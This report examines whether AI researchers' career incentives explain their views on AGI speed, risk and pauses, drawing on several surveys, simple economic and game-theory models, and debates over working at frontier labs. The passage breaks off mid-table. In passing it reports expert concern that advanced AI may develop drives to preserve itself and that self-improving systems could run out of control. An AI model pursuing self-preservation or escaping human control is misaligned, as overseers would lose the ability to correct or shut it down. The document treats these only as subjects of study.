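New AI PhDs have moved toward better-paid jobs in industry. The Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual study of North American computing departments, found that about 71% of them went to industry in 2022 and 20% to academia. In 2011 the shares were nearly equal, at a little over 40% each. "Industry" covers much more than frontier labs, so the survey does not show how many graduates went to work on AGI.

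Some researchers would join a lab even without the higher pay, because only a few companies can afford experiments on the largest models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Using agents at the median OpenAI researcher's October rate would cost $600,000 at list prices over a 250-day working year, which very few professors could spend on one person's tools.

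A lab job also impresses other employers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has told readers that top labs offer an excellent credential and "dynamic, impressive connections". Citations are a weaker reason to join a lab, since labs keep many of their best methods secret while professors can publish everything. But professors who want citations also have a reason to study large models, because so many other people work on them.

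Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, describes less material motives in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). Some people find working out how to create minds so profound that they feel they ought to take part. Others hope that AGI will arrive in time to save them from aging and death. A delay that makes little difference to later generations could mean that they die before it arrives. This motive should be strongest in older researchers, who have the least career left to lose. Grace replies that AI systems designed for medicine might extend people's lives without AGI, though she notes that others disagree.

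### Why someone who wants AGI later may still build it

Suppose that a year's delay to AGI is worth *v* to a researcher, that she would delay it by *d* years if she quit alone, and that quitting would cost her *c* in pay and in shares she has not yet received. If she considers only her own interests, she quits only if

*v* × *d* > *c*

Let *v* be $10 million, so she very much wants AGI to come later. Let *d* be one hour and *c* be $500,000. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so she would gain about $1,140 and lose $500,000 by quitting. She would have to delay AGI by a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days, to break even.

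Suppose a researcher values a one-year delay in AGI at $10 million, and stopping work would cost her $500,000. If everyone stopped and AGI came a year later, she and each person who shared her preferences and costs would be $9.5 million better off. A researcher can therefore work at a lab and favor a coordinated slowdown without inconsistency or hypocrisy.

An informal agreement among colleagues to quit would probably not be enough. If 438 researchers quit together and each departure delayed AGI by an hour, the total delay would be about 18 days and they would break even. If a thousand quit, they would all come out ahead. But each would do better still by keeping her job while the others quit, since her own departure adds only an hour.

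A researcher who owns shares could lose a lot of money even in a slowdown that binds everyone. If a year's pause cut the value of Anthropic's shares by a quarter, an employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose $11 million. That is more than the delay is worth to her, so she should oppose the pause. A colleague with $10 million in shares would lose $2.5 million and should still support it. Nobody knows how far a pause would lower share prices, if at all, since it would also save the labs money and might keep out new competitors.

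The model leaves out conscience. Some people would give up a lot of money to avoid taking part in something they think is wrong, even if their leaving changed nothing. It also leaves out what a researcher might achieve by staying. If *m* is what a clear conscience is worth to her and *i* is the value she places on her influence from inside, she quits if

*v* × *d* + *m* > *c* + *i*

With the figures above, *m* would have to be nearly $500,000 even if she had no influence. So when someone gives up a well-paid job to slow AI down, conscience explains the choice much better than career protection does.

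Her estimate of *d* could also be badly wrong. The delay is close to zero if her employer quickly finds someone just as good, but it could be weeks if she is one of the few people who understand a crucial method, or if her example persuades others. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any temporary delay as no delay.

The model's largest omission is the effect on other people, since an hour's delay affects about eight billion of them. A researcher who cared about everyone's gains as much as her own would give up $500,000 for an hour's delay if it were worth more than a hundredth of a cent to the average person. The model therefore explains very well why a selfish researcher who wants AGI later would keep building it, but it doesn't justify an unselfish researcher doing the same. She would need to believe either that leaving would cause no delay at all, or that she does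 more good by staying.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

People who hold that second belief usually argue that powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer does, so it is better for careful developers to be among the leaders. Leading developers can study the most capable models, set standards that others copy, and speak to governments with authority. Anthropic has long justified its existence this way. 80,000 Hours similarly tells job seekers that a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe.

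The claim that someone else would build AGI anyway is not enough to justify a careful lab staying at the frontier. By staying, the lab also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and it has to do enough good to make up for that.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt Ellen, 2024) argues that such research does more harm than good. Ellen thinks competition influences the labs more than they influence it. For example, DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic promised investors a model ten times more capable. Ellen argues that managers can move safety researchers to product work, and that people who work long hours among equally well-paid colleagues find it hard to keep their judgment. Safety research can also make products more useful and help labs attract idealistic recruits. These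 points are plausible, but the evidence for some of them is thin. Ellen acknowledges having heard only third-hand that Google was making safety researchers work on its Gemini model.

80,000 Hours replied that a job at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. Another reader argued that if a cautious person turns down a job, someone less cautious will take it, and the lab's staff as a whole will care less about safety. The reader thought cautious people might do even more good as ordinary engineers, because they would see more of what the lab was building and colleagues easily dismiss warnings from people whose job is to give them.

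Ellen replied that this argument considers only one person's choice. If organizations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community might begin to see the work as harmful. Ellen would even prefer the labs to hire less talented and "sketchy-looking" people, because they would make the labs less respectable. The disagreement is partly about *d*, since defenders of lab jobs assume that a single refusal changes almost nothing, while Ellen wants many refusals at once, which could change a lot.

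A researcher's influence from inside also depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. An independent trust chooses most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Other employees have a class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters, so a researcher who wants the company to slow down mostly has to persuade its leaders.

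A researcher who tries to slow AGI alone may achieve little. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its work only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. Much like the researcher in the model, the company would give up a great deal for a limited delay if it stopped alone, though as one of the few leading labs it would surely delay AGI by more than an hour.

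### Whether builders gain from racing

Grace doubts that racing is in the builders' interest. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players who each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

She then supposes a 50% chance that both players lose everything if anyone builds. The table shows your average gain or loss under these rules.

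| | The other player doesn't build | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 | −6 |
| You don't build | 0 | −10 |

Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build, and they can avoid the race without a treaty as long as each trusts the other to understand this.

Under the same rules, building is always worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never worthwhile if it is above 90%. Grace points out that her numbers are made up and that extinction is far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If a disaster means losing 100 units instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below about 8%.

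However, if the other player is already building, the limit stays at 90% however bad the disaster is, because in the game two builders are no more likely to cause a disaster than one, so joining does no extra harm. Much of the disagreement about staying at the frontier is about whether that assumption is realistic. Joining is worse than in the game if a second lab makes the first one cut corners, and better if the second lab is careful and the first copies its methods.

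Grace also built a model in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, AGI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends everything on speed. Because half of the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival, you do best by spending everything on safety, even though you are then certain to lose the race. Grace considers the objection that the rival may not use the research, which would weaken the result considerably. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace 2023), she argues that AI differs from a normal arms race because the winner may be the AI itself.

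Grace says her models are probably not very good, and uses them only to argue that the case for racing is far from obvious. They are good enough for that. But they are about developers who care how the race ends, and a lab also pays its researchers for taking part. An employee who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares has gained from the race even if it later ends badly for everyone. Grace allows for this when she writes that dangerous AI could benefit the people who decide to build it if the harms arrive much later.

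### Accusations of self-interested denial and self-interested alarm

People on both sides of the argument about AI risk accuse their opponents of self-interest. Critics of the field say researchers dismiss the danger so that they can carry on with their work. Critics of the warnings say people issue them to sell products, keep out competitors or create jobs in AI safety. The accusation explains nothing if it can be made against any opinion about risk, so accusers should have to identify something that people would not say or do if they had nothing to gain.

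Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and an author of the field's standard textbook, comes fairly close to this in *Human Compatible* (2019). AI researchers had spent decades answering philosophers who said that intelligent machines were impossible. Then, in 2016, a panel of prominent researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers saying this publicly, and it came during very rapid progress, just as people outside the field were becoming worried. He compares it to cancer researchers announcing that they had never expected to find a cure. He thinks the researchers felt that their field was under attack and united to defend it, an explanation based more on loyalty than on greed.

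The timing is suspicious, but a researcher can doubt AGI for good reasons, and many dislike exaggeration from their own side. According to The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, many researchers see lab leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing. The field as a whole doesn't deny the danger either. Grace notes that the median researcher surveyed put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. She also observes that people often accept the argument for AI risk without changing what they do. That may be a more common failing than the one Russell describes, and a survey of opinions would not detect it.

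Anthropic's filing to sell shares is some evidence against the claim that AI companies' warnings are marketing. The claim has some logic, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. But if alarm sold shares, Anthropic should have sounded most alarmed in the filing. Mowshowitz found that it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and, in his view, plays down the danger "quite a lot". A company may tell investors one thing and recruits another, and Ellen's complaint about idealistic recruits is compatible with the filing, because a reputation for being careful is what attracts them. But that reputation is valuable only if people already believe there is a danger, and the labs did not invent that belief, since Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

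In the 2023 debate over regulation, Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google Brain, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and use. Ellen likewise suspects the labs of favoring rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. But only some rules would give large companies this advantage. A company gains from a costly licensing system if it can pay and its rivals can't, but it gains much less from a limit on the size of its own next model. So the accusation is fair against a company that warns of catastrophe and then supports only the rules that hurt others.

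People with careers in AI safety need others to take the danger seriously, so they may well overrate it. The usual reply is that many of them could earn as much or more by making AI more capable, and Grace notes that a lot of them have gone on to do so. This shows that at least those who stayed in safety were not motivated only by money.

Safety researchers' incentives don't clearly favor the most extreme warnings either. A researcher at a lab is best off if people believe that AI is dangerous enough to need safety researchers but not so dangerous that the lab should stop. Grace describes a similar attitude among the people she knew before 2022. They worried about extinction and worked hard on making AI safe, but avoided discussing slowing it down, partly because the people building it were their friends and partly because they feared that less careful developers would pull ahead. If self-interest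 distorted their views, it probably made them too quiet about slowing AI rather than too alarmed.

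## What researchers say they want

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Of those who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

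Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Because they did not have to imagine slowing down while other projects continued at full speed, the question is a fairly good test of whether researchers want to hold AGI back to protect their careers.

But the question was about humanity's future rather than the respondent's own. A researcher might want a long delay for her own sake and still answer "much faster" because she expected AI to cure diseases. Many respondents also had little reason to want a delay to protect their jobs, since on average they expected AI research to remain a human job until after 2047.

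### Rejecting the fastest possible pace

A team at University College London put a blunter statement to researchers in a survey that ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written papers posted in four AI sections of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team offered no payment and received 4,260 usable responses, about 77% of them from people who worked in universities or research organizations. The sample is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

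According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 40% of respondents disagreed with the statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Nearly everyone who wanted slower progress should have disagreed, but people who were happy with the current pace could have disagreed too. The share who wanted a slowdown was therefore probably no higher than 40%, which is consistent with AI Impacts' 35%.

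A majority of the London respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. Two thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Respondents also wanted governments to spend more on AI for healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

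Open-source models would probably speed up AI development, because more people could build on them. They would also help academics who cannot afford to train large models. If self-interest influenced these answers, it gave university researchers a reason to want a bigger part in AI's development rather than to stop it.

### Opposition to a halt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It received 475 responses, about two thirds from academia and 19% from corporate research. Roughly a fifth of respondents were students. The report's introduction gives no response rate.

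According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal more narrowly, as a halt to AGI research until there are methods for fully controlling such systems. It reports that the majority either did not support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one. A researcher who would welcome a halt but expects some countries to ignore it might therefore have counted as an opponent, so the 70% probably overstates how many people object to a halt in principle.

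"Full control" is also a demanding condition. Anyone who believes nobody will ever fully control an advanced AI system would interpret the proposal as a permanent ban.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents to AAAI's survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% put AGI first. Respondents had to choose one, so it is unclear how many of the 77% wanted AGI at all. But few of them can have seen a halt as urgent, since most respondents doubted that current methods would produce AGI.

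They were willing to accept other constraints. The Decoder reports that 82% thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. Public control would interfere with those companies far more than a modest slowdown would.

These percentages probably describe fewer people than most readers assume. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the doubts about scaling to 76% of 475 respondents. However, AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered its questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, sampling error alone could move the 70% by about seven points either way. People who choose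 to answer questions about AGI may also have firmer opinions about it than their colleagues.

Researchers gave a similar answer when asked what governments should do about a much more specific technology, AI that has experiences of its own. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, 66% of the researchers disagreed with an outright ban. They were split on immediate regulation (41% in favor, 40% against), but 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. The public was more restrictive, with 66% wanting immediate regulation.

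For a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it called AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public was, but both groups wanted more regulation. In AAAI's ethics chapter, about 61% of respondents chose regulation as a key way to make AI safer, compared with 72% for technical research and 74% for education.

### Expecting benefits while fearing disaster

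Most AI researchers expect AI to do more good than harm. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist one day, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

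In the London survey, 54% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public in 2023, 28% thought the risks were greater.

Grace and colleagues cite two smaller surveys with similarly mixed results. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. About 36% of the 327 computational linguistics researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

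Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard tried to describe such combinations of hope and fear directly. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, found through a database of journal articles, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The response rate was 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, at 41%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were positive, and 9.5% were skeptical. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and only 4% were positive.

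Researchers can see high risks from AI without having a detailed theory of them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as keeping themselves running.

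In 2023, 70% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents also considered a problem Stuart Russell had raised, that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. A little over half called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

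Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 had, yet the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. If AI researchers became more hostile to AGI as it came to threaten them personally, they would probably have become more pessimistic about it. The 2023 survey drew on four new publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions.

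### How a researcher can hold all these views

Suppose a researcher scores a good outcome from AGI at 100, a bad one at −100 and no AGI at 0. She thinks there is an 85% chance of a good outcome at the current speed. Slower progress would give people more time to find mistakes, but it would also delay the benefits. The table shows how she might compare her options. All the numbers are invented.

| Pace | Chance of a good outcome | Cost of delay | Total score |
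|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed | 85% | 0 | 70 |
| Somewhat slower | 90% | 5 | 75 |
| Halt until control is certain | 98% | 40 | 56 |

She expects AGI to be beneficial on balance at any pace, prefers somewhat slower progress, and opposes a halt, and these views are consistent. If she thought slower progress would subtract 12 points instead of 5, perhaps because more patients would die waiting for cures, she would prefer the current speed. Two researchers who agree exactly about the danger can therefore prefer different speeds.

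Her opposition to a halt depends heavily on the score she gives the bad outcome. If she gave it −1,000, the current speed would score −65, slower progress −15 and the halt 38, so she would want the halt. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and still opposes a halt must think that a halt would have serious drawbacks, that it wouldn't work, or that extinction is not vastly worse than ordinary failure.

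Self-interest could produce some of the same answers. Somewhat slower progress would give researchers more years of work before machines replace them, whereas a halt to AGI research would put some of them out of work at once. The 30% who chose "somewhat slower" in 2023 could therefore include researchers who cared only about their careers and would reject a halt. The wish to keep a job does not explain why 39% wanted faster progress, though they may have expected to profit enough from AI to make up for losing their jobs.

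### How often researchers mention jobs

The London team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The team read each answer and assigned it to up to three of 51 categories. The table lists the four most common worries and some others that bear on resistance to AGI.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
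| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress stalling | 1.0% |
| Norms and direction of AI research | 0.9% |

Jobs came fourth, with about 260 answers. The example O'Donovan and colleagues print is about mass unemployment among white-collar workers, not the respondent's own job. Their example for loss of skills is more personal, from someone who feared becoming lazy and letting AI do the work. A few others worried about human creativity (1.0%) or about people losing their agency or sense of meaning to automation (1.0%). Even if all of these answers, and those about the state of AI research, came from people who felt threatened in their work, they would make up only about 12% of the total.

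Some researchers who worried about their own jobs may have picked another worry, such as AI spreading lies, because it sounded less selfish. The question also allowed only one worry, so it missed everyone for whom jobs came second, and it was not about pace. The London team did not ask people who rejected the fastest possible development for their reasons, and AI Impacts did not ask for reasons in its question about pace either. The surveys therefore show that AI researchers seldom name jobs as their main worry, but not how often jobs are the reason they want AI to slow down.

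AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. In two scenarios, near-full automation of labor either leaves most people economically powerless or makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives. Ranked by how many respondents chose "extreme concern", the loss of economic power came ninth and the loss of meaning came last.

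This suggests that researchers in 2023 were not very concerned about what Turing thought intellectuals would mind most. But the ratings had a thirty-year limit, and respondents on average did not expect full automation of labor until 2116. They may have rated these scenarios low because they thought them distant, rather than because they would accept them calmly.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI systems would improve their successors faster than people could follow, and might run out of control. Such systems would also take researchers' jobs, so the answers could reflect either fear. The interviewees disagreed about what to do, so they were probably not defending a common professional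 interest.

### Probabilities of disaster or one open answer

The London team and AI Impacts have each criticized the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asked them for the probability of human extinction. They argue that this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room for people to describe risks in their own terms. They present their own survey as a correction, since only 3% of its respondents were most worried about existential risk.

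Some of the people AI Impacts invited had similar complaints. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume someone will build HLMI, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

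Grace replies that the London survey is weaker in most respects, including its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts. The London team reports a rate of 7.6%. Both London figures are correct, but they count different people. Of those invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% gave answers that the team used. AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question, and 95% of them finished. The fairest comparison is therefore between completion rates, which were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London.

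A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Grace has some evidence on this. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have joined the survey to sound an alarm, yet their median estimate for human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, so they had no reason yet to drop out in annoyance. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer, but do not measure the effect.

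The two headline results do not conflict, though, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. A hundred researchers could all see a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 60% chance that it badly damages elections. If AI Impacts asked them for the probability of extinction, the median answer would be 5%. If the London team asked them for their greatest worry, 97 might name misinformation and three might name extinction.

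The surveys got similar answers to similar questions. The London team also gave respondents a list of possible harms, and 77% picked misinformation and fake news, more than picked any other harm. False information had also come first on AI Impacts' list.

It is a little odd that few people name extinction as their greatest worry when so many give it a 5% chance. Anyone who multiplied the chance of each harm by its size would surely rank a 5% chance of everyone dying above fake news. Perhaps people worry most about what they already see happening, in which case the open-ended question is a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is. Or perhaps they did not mean 5% literally. Grace considers the possibility that people who are not used to probabilities write "5%" for something they think is far less likely, which would make AI Impacts' question a poor guide too.

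The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. "Existential risk" was a separate category from "alignment and control" (4.0%), the development of advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the safety category was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". If all five categories were counted as existential risk, its share could be as much as 12%, which is still a minority.

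Both methods are limited as evidence of resistance, because fearing AI is different from wanting to slow it down. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and want faster progress in safety methods, or put it at zero and want AI to slow down because of misinformation. The questions about pace and halts are better evidence of what researchers want, and they are largely unaffected by the dispute.

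### How views may have changed since

Most of these answers predate the AI systems of 2026. The question about pace is more than three years old. Tech Brew notes that the London fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AAAI published its results in March 2025. None of these respondents had seen AI agents complete hours of research without help or solve famous problems in mathematics.

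A newer survey suggests that opinion has moved toward slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress, but that question covered AI in general rather than only the most capable models. The newer figure also combines slowing with stopping, so it doesn't show how many researchers want a complete stop. And if worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey could have found a majority even if opinion across the field had not changed.

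The majority for slowing down might also reflect a change in the speed of AI progress rather than in researchers' preferences. In 2023, 62% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred progress at the current speed or slower. If progress is now almost twice as fast, which would fit METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, someone who still wants the 2023 speed would have to answer "slower" today. If all 62% felt that way, we would expect a majority for slowing down.

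Employees of frontier labs are a small part of most of these samples, but 1,171 lab employees publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted society to be able to slow AI down if it needs to, so someone who thinks the current speed is fine could also sign.

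## Whether self-interest predicts researchers' views

If personal interests shape what AI researchers think, researchers with different interests should hold different views. The table shows, for each of the four incentives, which researchers should be keen on AGI and which should doubt it or want it later.

| Incentive | Keener on AGI | More doubtful, or keener on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, shares and prestige | Company staff | Academics |
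| Keeping one's job | Senior researchers, with few working years left | Junior researchers |
| Making discoveries oneself | Senior researchers, who have already made theirs | Junior researchers |
| Past investment in methods | People whose methods won | People whose methods lost |

Predictions based on self-interest partly conflict. Professors close to retirement have little to lose if a machine takes their jobs, so they should be relaxed about AGI. But they have probably also spent decades on methods that have gone out of fashion, which should make them doubt it. If both effects are real and about equally strong, a survey will find that these professors and their students hold similar views. So if a prediction fails, that is weaker evidence against an effect of self-interest than it seems.

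### Company staff and academics

Grace and colleagues break down by employer the 2023 AI Impacts forecasts of the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table gives the median probabilities.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

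Company staff were slightly more hopeful, as the prediction about pay implies, but both groups gave a median 5% chance of disaster. Their median answers to separate questions about human extinction were also 5%. Employees who wanted to feel better about their jobs would presumably lower their estimate of extinction risk first.

Respondents' views varied more with where they had studied than with who employed them. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America. Pay does not obviously explain these differences.

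The comparison is a poor test of opinion at frontier labs, though. "Industry" covers every kind of company, and if one in ten of these respondents worked at a frontier lab, the lab employees' answers could be extreme without moving the median much. Company staff were also underrepresented among respondents. AI Impacts offered participants $50, a small incentive for someone whose employer spends over $100,000 a month on her.

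The University College London team found clearer differences between sectors in its 2024 survey, but only some fit the prediction. As one would expect from people who profit from AI, researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none named the environment as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. However, company researchers were also more likely to worry most about hype (7%, compared with 4% in universities), even though hype tends to raise the value of their shares.

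The London team's question about training data is a better test, because a respondent's opinion can conflict with her employer's interest. Among researchers in industry, 43% said AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission, a rule that would cost those companies a great deal. Among academics the figure was 47%, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the sectors. Some of the industry respondents work for companies that don't train large models and would lose little, but self-interest still predicts the answers to this question poorly.

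Jobs were the greatest worry for 9% of company researchers and 7% of university researchers. That difference is small enough to be chance, though people without tenure might well worry more about losing their jobs. The London team counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Comparing two groups on all 51 categories of worry should therefore turn up two or three "significant" differences even if the groups think alike. The difference on hype is much too large to dismiss as chance.

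### Junior and senior researchers

If researchers fear for their jobs or their future discoveries, the youngest should be the most worried. Among all respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 57.8% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty.

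These groups overlap, since everyone with twenty years of experience also has five, so the figures understate the contrast. The median suggests that about half of the respondents had been in their field for less than five years. If so, roughly 61% of those newer respondents must have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 13 percentage points more than among the veterans.

This difference is in the predicted direction, but other measures of seniority show a weaker pattern. The share was 58.8% among people who had started a doctorate by 2018 and 54.7% among those who had started by 2003. Among people with at least 100 citations it was 62.3%, higher than among all respondents, and among those with at least 10,000 it was 56.3%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. Experienced researchers may also be less worried because they have heard alarming predictions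 about AI before.

The question was about humanity's future, and a threatened career gives researchers no direct reason to be pessimistic about that. It could affect their answers indirectly through motivated reasoning, because a researcher who would like AGI stopped may be more drawn to arguments that it is dangerous. Asking how fast researchers want AI to progress would be a much better test of self-interest. Grace and colleagues compare senior and junior researchers' forecasts but not their answers about pace. They have released anonymized data, so someone else may be able to make that comparison.

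### People whose methods won or lost

None of these surveys sorted respondents by whether their own methods had succeeded, so years in the field and citations are rough substitutes. A respondent with twenty years of experience in 2023 had started well before neural networks became dominant. A highly cited respondent was more likely than most to have worked on something that succeeded. If past investment makes people doubt AGI, veterans should have given later dates for HLMI and highly cited researchers earlier ones.

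Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of either on the dates, but this leaves the prediction largely untested. They had this information for only about 210 people in one case and 230 in the other, and divided each set into four groups, so they would probably have detected only a large difference. Citations are also a poor measure of whose methods won, because researchers keep the citations they earned for methods that later lost.

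### People who think AGI is inevitable

The London team asked whether AGI is inevitable but did not define AGI. About 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

This fits poorly with the theory that researchers resist AGI to protect their careers. Under that theory, those who expect AGI should be the ones who want it delayed, since only they have reason to fear it. Some of them may have thought it inevitable but too distant to affect them, but the theory would still give them no reason to want AGI sooner than others do.

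Self-interest of the opposite kind could explain the result, since a researcher who expects to profit from AGI has a reason to believe in it and to want it soon. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks AGI is possible also expects larger benefits from it. Another is that people may come to accept what they think they can't prevent.

About 5% of the people who thought AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A researcher who adjusted her beliefs to suit her salary would presumably decide that AGI is coming and that it is safe, so this difference suggests the believers weren't just believing what suited them. Hype was the main concern for 10% of the doubters, compared with 2% of the believers.

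### Worried and unworried experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who said when they wanted AGI were therefore saying when they wanted a machine that could do their own jobs better than they could.

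Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Across all respondents, preferred timing correlated with beliefs about what AI is. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI soon. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who thought of AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves, and tended to want AGI later or never.

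The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
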